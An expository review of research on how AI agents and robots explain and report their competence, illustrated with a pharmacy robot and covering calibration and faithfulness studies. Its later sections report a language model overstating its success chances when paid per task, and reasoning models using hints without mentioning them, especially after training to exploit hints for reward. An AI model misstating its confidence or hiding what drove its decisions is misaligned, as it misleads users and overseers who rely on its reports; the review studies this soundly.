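More detail can also do harm. In another study in the review, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. When it gave a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", people relied on it less blindly and chose better routes. When it added how old the information was ("1 hour"), they did about as badly as people who got no reason. The review suggests that the extra detail was ambiguous. Someone told about hour-old fog has to work out whether it has cleared. In a second experiment, where people already had information about both routes, giving reasons hurt those prone to complacency more than it helped anyone else.

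### Turning a planner's numbers into sentences

The transparency model describes what to show but not how an agent could produce it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, generated explanations from a robot's own planning model. It was a POMDP, the kind of model that Lee and colleagues' shopping robot used. The researchers wrote a sentence template for each part of the model, and the robot filled in the current values. Adapted to the pharmacy, with invented details, the templates might produce these sentences:

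| Part of the planning model | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Action | Please read this label. |
| Belief about the situation | I am 58% sure that it says 5 mg. |
| Likely outcomes | If I read it alone, there is a 42% chance of an error. |
| Observation | My camera can't make out the last two letters. |
| Reliability of the sensors | I misread about four in ten handwritten labels. |
| Rewards | An error would be worse than interrupting you. |

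#### Testing the sentences on people

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested some of these templates online. Each participant searched eight buildings in each of three missions with a simulated scout robot. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to take about 30 seconds to put on protective gear. A participant who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

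One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. The robot gave its assessment alone or with one of three additions: readings from its chemical-weapons sensor and camera, readings from both plus a microphone, or its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the results for the faulty robot.

| Message | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Claimed understanding (1–7) | Missions completed | Correct decisions |
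|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 52% | 72% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 4.46 | 43% | 74% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 5.71 | 94% | 87% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 97% | 92% |

The two-sensor message didn't help because the camera was the faulty part. A participant who read that the camera had detected no gunmen still didn't know whether to wear the gear. The microphone could pick up a suspicious conversation that contradicted the camera, and the robot's confidence fell when its readings conflicted, so people could tell from either of the other messages when to be careful. With the robot that was always right, no message made a significant difference.

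The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers tested the first two messages in one round and added the others in a second round, after seeing that the two-sensor message hadn't worked. They also removed some advice about protective gear from the later messages. They excluded 18 of the 220 participants for incomplete data, and all 18 had worked with a robot that gave explanations. These problems are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 percentage points in missions completed.

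The gap is harder to interpret. The useful messages gave people new information about the buildings, which they could use without understanding the robot at all. A rule such as "wear the gear if confidence is below 75%" would have been enough. The study measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood the robot's decisions. People who saw only a percentage said they understood them much better, although the percentage gave them no information about the robot's camera.

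A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, reports results for 140 people, but the two papers' averages are almost identical in the conditions they share. They probably share participants, so the companion paper isn't independent support. It does show that people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18) when both robots stated their confidence.

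Neither paper tested the sensor-reliability template, the closest one to a self-model, and none of the messages compared the robot's abilities with the person's. The trials therefore don't show whether an explanation based on who can do what would help, but they suggest that Ana should be able to tell from an explanation what to do next.

#### From templates to language models

Templates limit the robot to sentences its designers anticipated. An agent with a language model can phrase an explanation to suit the conversation, as Yu and colleagues' household robot did in 2025 when it told a reluctant partner that it couldn't use scissors. But if the language model also supplies the numbers, it may overstate its chances of success, as most language models do when they forecast their own performance. Designers can avoid this by taking the counts from the agent's record, calculating the comparison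 and the condition in ordinary code, and using the language model only to write the sentence. Another program could check that the numbers in the sentence match the record.

### Finding out what the person believes

The same explanation won't suit everyone. If Ana already knows that the robot struggles with smudged ink, she doesn't need to be told. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot could infer a person's beliefs about it from what the person does.

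The researchers recruited 73 students at a US military school for a similar search, with eight missions of 15 buildings each. In each mission, a participant made a sequence of 15 choices to follow or ignore the robot's advice, which was wrong about three buildings. To predict what a new participant believed, the method found the earlier participants whose sequences differed from theirs in the fewest places and used those people's survey answers. The researchers compared this with a prediction based on everyone's answers.

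The similar participants gave a better prediction for 84% of people on the statement that the robot was capable of performing its tasks, and for 70% on the statement that the person understood how the robot made its decisions. A figure of 50% would mean that the person's choices were no help. When the researchers used only the most common sequences, the figures fell to 75% and 52%. A robot can therefore learn something from people's choices about how capable they think it is, but much less about whether they understand it.

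The choices also revealed a mistake that a better explanation might correct. Some participants ignored the robot when its confidence was below 80%, which was the right cut-off. Others, given the same percentages, ignored it below about 90%, and so dismissed a correct warning of chemical weapons given with 86% confidence. If the robot recognised that someone was using the higher cut-off, it could tell them the right one, much as the condition in Ana's explanation gives her the figure of 0.72. Pynadath and colleagues didn't test explanations adapted in this way.

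In the pharmacy, the robot might notice that Ana keeps sending smudged labels back to it and infer that she overestimates its ability to read them. But it would have to ask her whether she knows why it misreads them.

### Correcting a mistaken picture of the robot

Once the robot has some idea of what Ana believes, it can look for the belief that makes its behaviour seem odd to her. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) objected that planning systems usually explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task, and called this a soliloquy. It proposed explaining how the robot's model differs from the person's picture of it.

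Let C(plan, model) be the cost of a plan according to a model, and C\*(model) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model R, but not in the person's picture H:

C(plan, R) = C\*(R), but C(plan, H) > C\*(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns H into a new picture H′ in which the gap C(plan, H′) − C\*(H′) is smaller. It is complete if the gap is 0, which means the robot's plan is also the best one in the person's corrected picture. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't close the gap with a falsehood. A search program tries sets of corrections to find the smallest complete set. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation in terms of this complete kind.

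In the researchers' example, a Fetch robot carries a block to another place. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. Someone who doesn't know these three facts expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, so the tucking looks pointless. To make sense of the plan, that person only needs to learn that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked.

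This explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If somebody tells her that the robot must lower its body before moving, but not that tucking does this, the plan seems to be missing a step. The robot could prevent this by also explaining at the start that tucking lowers its body. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it. Monotonic explanations tend to be longer.

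#### A smudged label

Suppose the pharmacy robot now keeps separate records for clear and smudged labels. It brings Ana a smudged label, and she is annoyed because she believes the robot reads smudged labels well. She is wrong about the robot in three ways.

| The robot's chance of... | Robot's estimate | Ana's belief |
|---|---|---|
| reading a smudged label | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| reading a clear label | 0.86 | 0.95 |
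| counting tablets | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Assume that Ana and the robot agree on her chance of reading the label, 0.82. By the robot's estimates, reading the label alone is worth about −11 points and asking her is worth 1.5. In Ana's picture, the robot could earn about 6 points by reading it alone, so the request looks like a waste of her time. If she replaces 0.86 with 0.29 in the first row, asking becomes the best choice in her picture too. Correcting either of the other rows would not change the best choice for this label. The smallest complete explanation is therefore that the robot has read only one of five smudged labels correctly.

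Sometimes the robot has to correct more than one belief. If Ana also thought that an interruption lost 5 points instead of 3, then even after the first correction, asking her would seem to be worth −0.5 points, slightly worse than leaving the label unread. But Ana probably knows better than the robot how disruptive its interruptions are. Because the method treats the robot's model as the standard, the robot would try to talk her out of a belief that may be right. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to dispute a correction and change the robot's model instead. The robot's estimate for smudged labels should be questioned too, since it depends on five results.

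The robot could also avoid explaining by doing what Ana expects, which is to read the label itself. This makes sense when the expected choice is nearly as good as the best one, but here it would lose about 13 points compared with asking her.

#### What the method assumes

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the person's picture, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Ana is unlikely to calculate the value of each option in her head, so she may need the comparison as well as the corrected figure. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that people value some more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

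Another approach is for the robot to explain what the person asks about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why didn't you read it yourself?" into a constraint on the plan. The robot can work out the best plan in which it reads the label itself, and show Ana that this plan is worth −11 points, compared with 1.5 for the plan it chose. The robot doesn't need to know what Ana believes, but she has to ask.

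Some evidence suggests that people explain plans by correcting the listener's picture of the situation. In a study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, students played the robot in a disaster scenario and marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 routes. The 12 students who weren't told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps, which took little effort because the maps were small. Another ten were asked to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations contained only the smallest set of changes that fully justified the route. Many students in the first group also added written comments, and the students were less sure that the corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary. This part of the study examined how people give explanations, so it doesn't show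 whether the smallest set helps the person who receives it.

### Showing inability through movement

A robot with an arm can sometimes use movement instead of words to show what it can't do. Lee and colleagues' robot did this by hovering its hand over sweets it couldn't pick up. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed a way to generate such movements automatically, so that people can see both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

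Suppose the robot has gripped a cup that is too heavy to lift. Its gripper has to stay where it is, but its elbow, shoulder and base can move. The program looks for a smooth movement in which these other parts imitate what the gripper would have done. Each part adds to the movement's score according to

v × w × (cos θ)^k

where v is how far the part moves, w is how far the gripper should have moved, and θ is the angle between the two directions. A larger k makes matching the direction more important than moving a long way. For the heavy cup, the best movement raises the elbow while the gripper holds on. The robot makes this movement quickly, returns more slowly, and does it three times in all.

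The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half the participants saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot repeat the action up to the point where it failed. Participants then ranked four possible goals. The correct goal was ranked first by 95% of those who saw the new movements and 60% of the others. The real cause of the failure was harder to recognise. Among five possible causes, its average rank was 2.0 for those who saw the new movements and 3.0 for the others, so even with the new movements, many people ranked another cause higher.

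The movements don't show whether an object can't be moved or the robot is too weak to move it. Ana would need to know which, because she can pull open a stiff drawer herself but has to find the key to a locked one. The method also works only when the robot can't move its gripper to where it should go. It can't express a failure of perception, so the pharmacy robot would still need words or a screen to tell Ana that it can't read a label.

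### When to explain

Following the robot's reasons takes some of Ana's limited attention away from the labels. If she needed 2 points' worth of time to take in the evidence, the comparison and the condition, the value of asking her would fall from 1.5 points to −0.5. The robot would then do better to leave the label unread than to ask and explain fully.

A single explanation before the shift takes much less of her time. Suppose the robot uses 5 points' worth of her time to tell her which labels it will bring her and why. Over 20 labels, that is 0.25 points each, and asking is still worth about 1.3 points. During the shift, the robot can just say "smudged" when it hands her a label. Afterwards, she can go through the day's requests with it and question any that seemed unnecessary.

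The National Academies committee reports a similar argument by Miller (2021) that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate an AI system while they work, so they should learn about it in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. Others argue that systems which keep learning while in use need to provide more live information, because what people learned in the briefing will soon be out of date. The committee did not settle which information people should get at which time.

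Experiments on live displays have had mixed results on whether extra information slows people down. In Mercado and colleagues' study, people made better decisions with more information and took no longer to make them. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display, decisions again improved, but people took significantly longer. In Helldin and colleagues' study of target identification, people were more accurate with more information, but they decided more slowly and had a higher workload. Whether the extra time matters depends on the job, since Ana can spare a few seconds for a label but a pilot may not be able to.

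A briefing also has to reflect changes in the robot. The committee notes that developers can update a system remotely with little notice to its users, and it recommends research into quick ways to convey what has changed, perhaps starting from what the person already understands. For example, if a new camera raised the robot's estimate for smudged labels above 0.72, the robot would stop bringing them to Ana, and she might wonder whether it had broken down. At her next break, the robot could tell her that it has a new camera and now reads smudged labels itself.

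## Do people work better with an agent that reports its competence?

Suppose the pharmacy robot starts to announce its chance of reading each label correctly. Ana may think better of the robot (a change in trust) or let it read more labels by itself (a change in reliance), and the pharmacy may make fewer errors (a change in team performance). Any of these changes can happen without the others.

Trusting a robot more improves results only where its accuracy justifies the trust. Suppose Ana decides whether she or the robot reads each of 100 labels, half clear and half smudged. The robot correctly reads 86% of the clear labels and 29% of the smudged ones, while Ana correctly reads 82% of each kind.

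| Ana lets the robot read... | Labels read correctly |
|---|---|
| no labels | 82 |
| every label | about 58 |
| only the clear labels | 84 |

If the robot's announcements made her trust it with everything, the pharmacy would lose about 24 correct readings. If they made her trust it more with clear labels and less with smudged ones, the pharmacy would gain two correct readings, and she would have half as many labels to read. A survey of her overall trust in the robot can't distinguish these outcomes.

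The greater trust that people reported in Lee and colleagues' shopping robot is therefore weak evidence that the robot helped. Wang, Pynadath and Hill's trials with a scout robot are more informative, because they also measured how many missions people completed.

The trials described below were also laboratory or online experiments with set tasks, and none followed people at their jobs. In many of them, people learned at once whether an answer was right, whereas a pharmacist may learn of a misread label days later, or never.

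### Better self-assessment with the same accuracy

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two image classifiers that were equally accurate but differed in how well they could predict their own errors. Each classifier sorted pictures into ten kinds, such as cats and ships, and got 80% of them right. Their system had three parts:

- *Self-assessment.* The baseline classifier used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence. The other had a second neural network, trained to output 1 when the classifier's label was right and 0 when it was wrong.
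- *Trust prediction.* Another network estimated the person's trust from the classifier's accuracy, its confidence, and whether the person had gone along with its requests.
- *Requests for help.* In the first round of the experiment, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points if the person refused a request and rose by five if the person stepped in unasked. In the second round, a network that predicted whether the person would help, using the trust estimate and the classifier's confidence, replaced the threshold.

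Eight people took part in each round. All 16 were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked. Each person labelled 50 pictures with each classifier. The screen showed whether the classifier requested help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture. The person then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their trust in it.

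The table gives the averages per 50 pictures in the first round.

| | Baseline | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Classifier's errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Needless takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

In the first round, people reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with trained self-assessment, and in the second, about 52% more. The paper summarises this as a gain of about 40%.

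The table shows that the 5-point gain in team accuracy came from people correcting more of the classifier's errors. Each classifier made ten errors in 50 pictures. People corrected about five of the baseline classifier's errors and between seven and eight of the other's. They also labelled fewer pictures themselves, about 12 with the other classifier compared with 15 with the baseline.

Since the classifiers were equally accurate, the improvement came from directing the person's help to the right pictures. People relied on this classifier more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so their greater trust in its requests was justified. But in a survey after the first round, they also rated it as performing better, although its labels were no more accurate. Some of the extra trust may have come from this mistake. Working alone, the classifier would still have mislabelled one picture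 in five.

The result may not hold for harder work. The researchers chose clear pictures of familiar objects, which a person could label correctly nearly every time, whereas Ana misreads some labels herself. The result may also not hold for people new to AI, because all the participants had experience with it.

The first request rule could also go wrong with a busy partner. If Ana refused several requests because she was on the phone, the robot would treat her refusals as a sign that it didn't need help. The threshold would fall, and the robot would stop asking about labels it was likely to misread.

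### Stating confidence or saying nothing

Both HRL classifiers asked for help and displayed their confidence, so the experiment compared good self-assessment with poor self-assessment. It didn't test whether reporting confidence is better than not reporting it.

*The reciprocal influence of human and AI metacognition in human–AI collaboration* (Chiu, 2026), a master's thesis, comes closer to that comparison. In the study, 65 people sorted Chinese words into related groups with the help of an AI. One version of the AI stated its confidence, admitted doubts and pointed out that it could be wrong, while the other gave no such cues. People who worked with the first version found more correct groups and submitted fewer wrong ones, but their overall trust and satisfaction were no higher.

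Chiu concludes that the cues help people judge each suggestion and don't simply make the AI seem more trustworthy. They may matter most to people who did poorly on a separate test of how well they judge their own accuracy. Without the cues, these people were more likely to ask the AI for answers or let it take the lead. With only 65 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

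#### Sharing beliefs about a person's goal

An agent can also report its beliefs about what its partner is trying to do. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this with a simple online game. The participant walked to one of several numbered workstations, and an agent had to infer the destination from the participant's movements and bring the right tool. One group could always see which stations the agent considered possible, a second could press a button to see this, and a third could not see it.

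Among the 279 people in the analysis, the groups took about the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and about the same time (p = 0.928), and reported similar mental effort. Satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.11), although according to the paper's subtitle, sharing beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration.

The claim depends on participants' written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. For example, 36% of those who couldn't see the agent's beliefs called its behaviour confusing, while 49% of those who could always see them described trying to influence the agent. These answers suggest that some people understood the agent better, but are weak evidence that people liked working with it more.

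The agent's movements also showed roughly where it expected the participant to go, so displaying its beliefs may have added little. Those beliefs were about the participant's goal, not about who could do what, so the result doesn't show that reports of competence are useless. If the robot reports that it will probably misread a label, Ana has a reason to take over. The participant in this study could respond only by walking a route that made their goal clearer.

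People's opinion of an AI can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, studied three-person teams working with an AI advisor on simulated missions. A team's performance affected its members' views of their own teamwork, but had no significant effect on their views of the advisor.

### What people infer from a language model's answer

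Users of language models usually see an answer and an explanation, but not a probability that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether users can tell from the answer and explanation when a model is likely to be wrong. They had 301 people read questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

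The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers or to its own answer being true. The table gives the AUROC for both when people saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

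The models' probabilities therefore contained information that was missing from their explanations. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at spotting wrong answers.

These models are old, but newer models' internal signals may not be much better. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

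#### Longer explanations and plainer doubts

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of different lengths that described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

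People responded to the stated doubt. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that people read "I am not sure" when that confidence was low, their estimates of its accuracy were closer and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

But the matching didn't improve people's own answers. They could recognise doubtful answers from the model without knowing better ones. In the experiments with multiple-choice questions, they saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

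As the asking rule implies, a warning helps only if someone else is more likely to be right than the agent. Ana could read a smudged label herself if the agent warned her about it, but for a question in particle physics she would need to know whom else to ask.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Even a clearly stated probability may be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and that the gap was larger on harder questions.

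*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of a gap of about this size. In the first experiment, 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs. Each person chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

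| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of its advice, or slightly more. They accepted more of its wrong suggestions when it was overconfident and rejected more of its right ones when it was underconfident.

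The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, although one group followed its advice much more often than another. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was too low. Ana's manager would also miss the robot's overconfidence if they measured only trust.

#### Warning people about it

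In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During a practice phase, participants also learned whether each answer was right, and then saw a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

Warning people didn't significantly improve their results. Those warned about the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. Their average trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 for people in the first experiment, who had no warning. The AI was still right 70% of the time, so people could have subtracted ten points from its stated confidence and otherwise relied on it as before. Instead, they seem to have treated the inaccurate confidence figures as a sign that the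 AI's answers were poor.

#### Learning to correct it

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence under the right conditions. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour an AI judged most common and how confident it was. They had to decide whether the AI was right, and found out immediately afterwards. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

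| AI's confidence | Correct decisions in first 10 trials | Correct decisions in last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to believe it only when its confidence was above about 75%, and people came close to using this rule within 50 trials. People found it much harder to adjust to reversed confidence, where the AI was right more often when it stated a low figure. After 30 trials, 44% of that group still made the correct decision at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

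The AI's confidence was an unusually easy signal to learn from. Someone who knew the best rule could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the way the researchers generated its confidence implies an AUROC above 0.99. If the AUROC had been 0.75, like that of the older language models' internal confidence, even someone who knew the best rule would have been right only about 68% of the time, assuming the same bell-shaped spread of confidence. Participants also had no other work to do, got an answer after every trial, and finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes.

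The pharmacy could create some of these conditions in training. The robot could read 50 labels with known answers, state its confidence in each reading, and let Ana guess whether it was right before showing her the answer. She might learn which of its confidence figures to believe. But she would have to learn again if an update changed the robot's confidence. It would also be easier to correct the robot's figures than to train every pharmacist to correct them.

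### How the agent's confidence affects the person's

An agent's reports can also change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time. In the middle stage, the AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was about 80%, so it was well calibrated overall.

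People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer afterwards. This happened whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Their accuracy without the AI's help didn't change and averaged about 64% over the three stages.

For most people, this made their confidence less accurate. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence took them further from their own success rate. Before they worked with the AI, people with higher confidence tended to be slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the two later stages.

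Telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. In the groups that received this feedback, average confidence in the final stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. No group did all three stages without the AI, so practice or tiredness may also have contributed to the change. The session lasted about half an hour, too short to show whether months of work with a confident AI would have a larger effect.

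Overconfident people may reject help they need. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on an AI's recommendations. In the pharmacy, a robot that reports 95% confidence in its tablet counts could make Ana more confident in her own counts, which are right about 60% of the time, and she might then turn down its offers to help.

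Ana's confidence may move towards the robot's, which is another reason for the robot to estimate her capability from her results and not from how sure she says she is. Asking for her confidence before showing its own wouldn't fully prevent this. In the income experiment, participants gave their answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's, and their confidence still moved towards the AI's over the session.

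### Agents with a reason to overstate their competence

The agents in these trials gained nothing by appearing more competent than they were. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines an agent that could benefit from doing so, because it earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it fails. The user can always do the task herself, but with more effort.

If success is worth r to her, her own effort costs e and the fee is c, then she should delegate when

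chance of success × r − c > r − e

or when the chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. For example, if success is worth $10, her effort costs $6 and the fee is $2, she should delegate only when the agent's chance is above 0.6. The agent knows its chance and reports it as either high or low.

Arghal and colleagues prove that in the two-round version of this game, an agent trying to earn as much as possible will not always report its chance of success honestly. If the user believes the agent is honest, she will blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so the agent can overstate its chance without damaging its reputation. Because she sees how well the agent performs only when she gives it a task, it sometimes has a reason to report a low chance, so that she does the task herself and never sees it fail.

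A language model was then put in the agent's role and given its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Poor self-assessment can't explain this, because the model had been given the correct figures. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chances, the incentive made its reports less well calibrated and less informative.

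The researchers calculate that with reports like these, the user would lose 68% of the value she could gain from delegating. She could recover less than a third of this loss by learning how the agent reports. She can't recover the rest because the agent gives the same high report for many tasks it will complete and many it will fail.

The user in this study was a mathematical model, so we don't know how quickly real people would notice the exaggeration. Commercial assistants may also have no explicit instruction to win more work. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* points out that if people prefer assistants that sound confident, training on their preferences may reward overconfidence in a similar way.

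A pharmacy could reduce the incentive through its contract with the robot's supplier. If the supplier earned $2 for each label the robot read, it would profit from every label, including the smudged ones. If the supplier instead earned $2 for each correct reading and paid $3 for each error, it would lose money on average on labels the robot had less than a 0.6 chance of reading correctly. The supplier would then have a reason to make the robot report those labels honestly and pass them to Ana.

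## Does the stated reason reflect what drove the decision?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that actually produced a decision. An explanation can have low faithfulness even when its claims about ability are true. Suppose Ana reads labels better than a robot, but the robot brings her every handwritten label after six because of a rule its programmer wrote. If the robot explains that it misreads four labels in ten, she may ask the manager for a better camera, but the robot will go on bringing her the labels because the rule still applies.

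### Two designs

The pharmacy robot chooses its action by putting its recorded estimates, 6 of 10 and 8 of 9, into a formula. Anyone with the record can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the action the robot took and the reason it stated. Designers have built systems like this for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with its own explanation system, and notes that rule-based programs can show the rule they executed.

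An office assistant built on a language model might instead read the same record in its prompt, write "Ask Ana", and then write a reason. Because the model has already written its choice, it can write a reason that fits, regardless of what led to that choice. Even if the model writes its reasoning first, the choice can still depend on something the reasoning leaves out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson as evidence that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

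If a language model only writes the sentence, the explanation is still checkable, provided that ordinary code really does make the choice.

In the first design, repeating the sum shows only that the explanation matches the calculation. The record used in the calculation may still be wrong. Suppose the pharmacy scored the robot's readings by comparing them with Ana's, and two of the robot's four "errors" were really hers. The robot's true record would be 8 of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.75, and it should have read the label on its own.

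The categories may also be wrong. If the robot pools clear and smudged labels, it asks Ana about a clear label. Asking is worth 1.5 points, while reading the label without her help would be worth about 5.7. The explanation "I have read six of ten handwritten labels correctly" is still faithful, because it gives the robot's actual reason for asking, even though asking was the worse choice.

### Changing the record

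A tester can find out whether the robot's record drove its choice by changing the record and leaving everything else fixed, including the label, Ana's record, the points and the time of day. If the tester changes the robot's record from 6 of 10 to 9 of 10, its distribution becomes Beta(10,2), with a mean of 0.83.

| Robot's record | Its estimate | Value of reading alone | Value of asking Ana | Best choice |
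|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.58 | −2.5 | 1.5 | Ask Ana |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 1.5 | Read alone |

A robot that follows the rule will now read the label itself, and its stated reason should change from "I have read six of ten and you have read eight of nine" to something like "I have read nine of ten, so I didn't interrupt you".

With a language model, the tester edits the record in the prompt and compares the replies. There are four possible results.

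| Choice | Stated reason | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The record affected both, so the reason may be faithful |
| Changes | Stays the same | The record affected the choice, but the reason leaves it out |
| Stays the same | Changes | The reason follows the record, but the record didn't decide the choice |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The record decided neither, so a reason that cites it is wrong |

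If the choice changes and the reason doesn't, the agent might be saying both times that it went by how busy Ana was, although she was equally busy both times. When the robot makes the same choice but gives a different reason, the after-six rule may be driving the choice. For example, at 6 of 10, the robot hands the label over and says that it misreads too many labels. At 9 of 10, it still hands the label over but says that a second check is safer.

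If changing the AI's record changes neither its stated reason nor its choice, whether the reason is faithful depends on whether it relied on the record. "After six, handwriting goes to a person" is a faithful reason because the rule applies whatever the record shows. "I read handwriting badly" is unfaithful because the AI gave the same reason and made the same choice even when its record showed nine out of ten correct.

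Even when the choice and the stated reason both change with the record, a language model might have made the choice from the record and then separately written a reason to fit them. Smaller changes to the record give a stricter test. Suppose the agent says it would read alone if it rated itself above 0.72. Its estimate is 0.67 at 7 of 10 and 0.75 at 8 of 10, so it should stop asking at 8. If it switches only at 10 of 10, the agent has misstated its cut-off.

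The test can also miss a real cause. Suppose either the rule or the comparison is enough to make a robot hand over a label. Changing the record at seven o'clock then has no effect, because the rule already triggers the handover. Repeating the test at five o'clock, when the rule doesn't apply, would show that the record matters too.

A language model may also choose differently from one run to the next, so a single run with each record proves little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. Unlike the changed-record test, this one did not examine the reason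 the model gave.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Many experiments on faithfulness use a hint in place of the record. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the stated reason leaves out what caused the switch.

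Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, giving them six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or information they shouldn't have had. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

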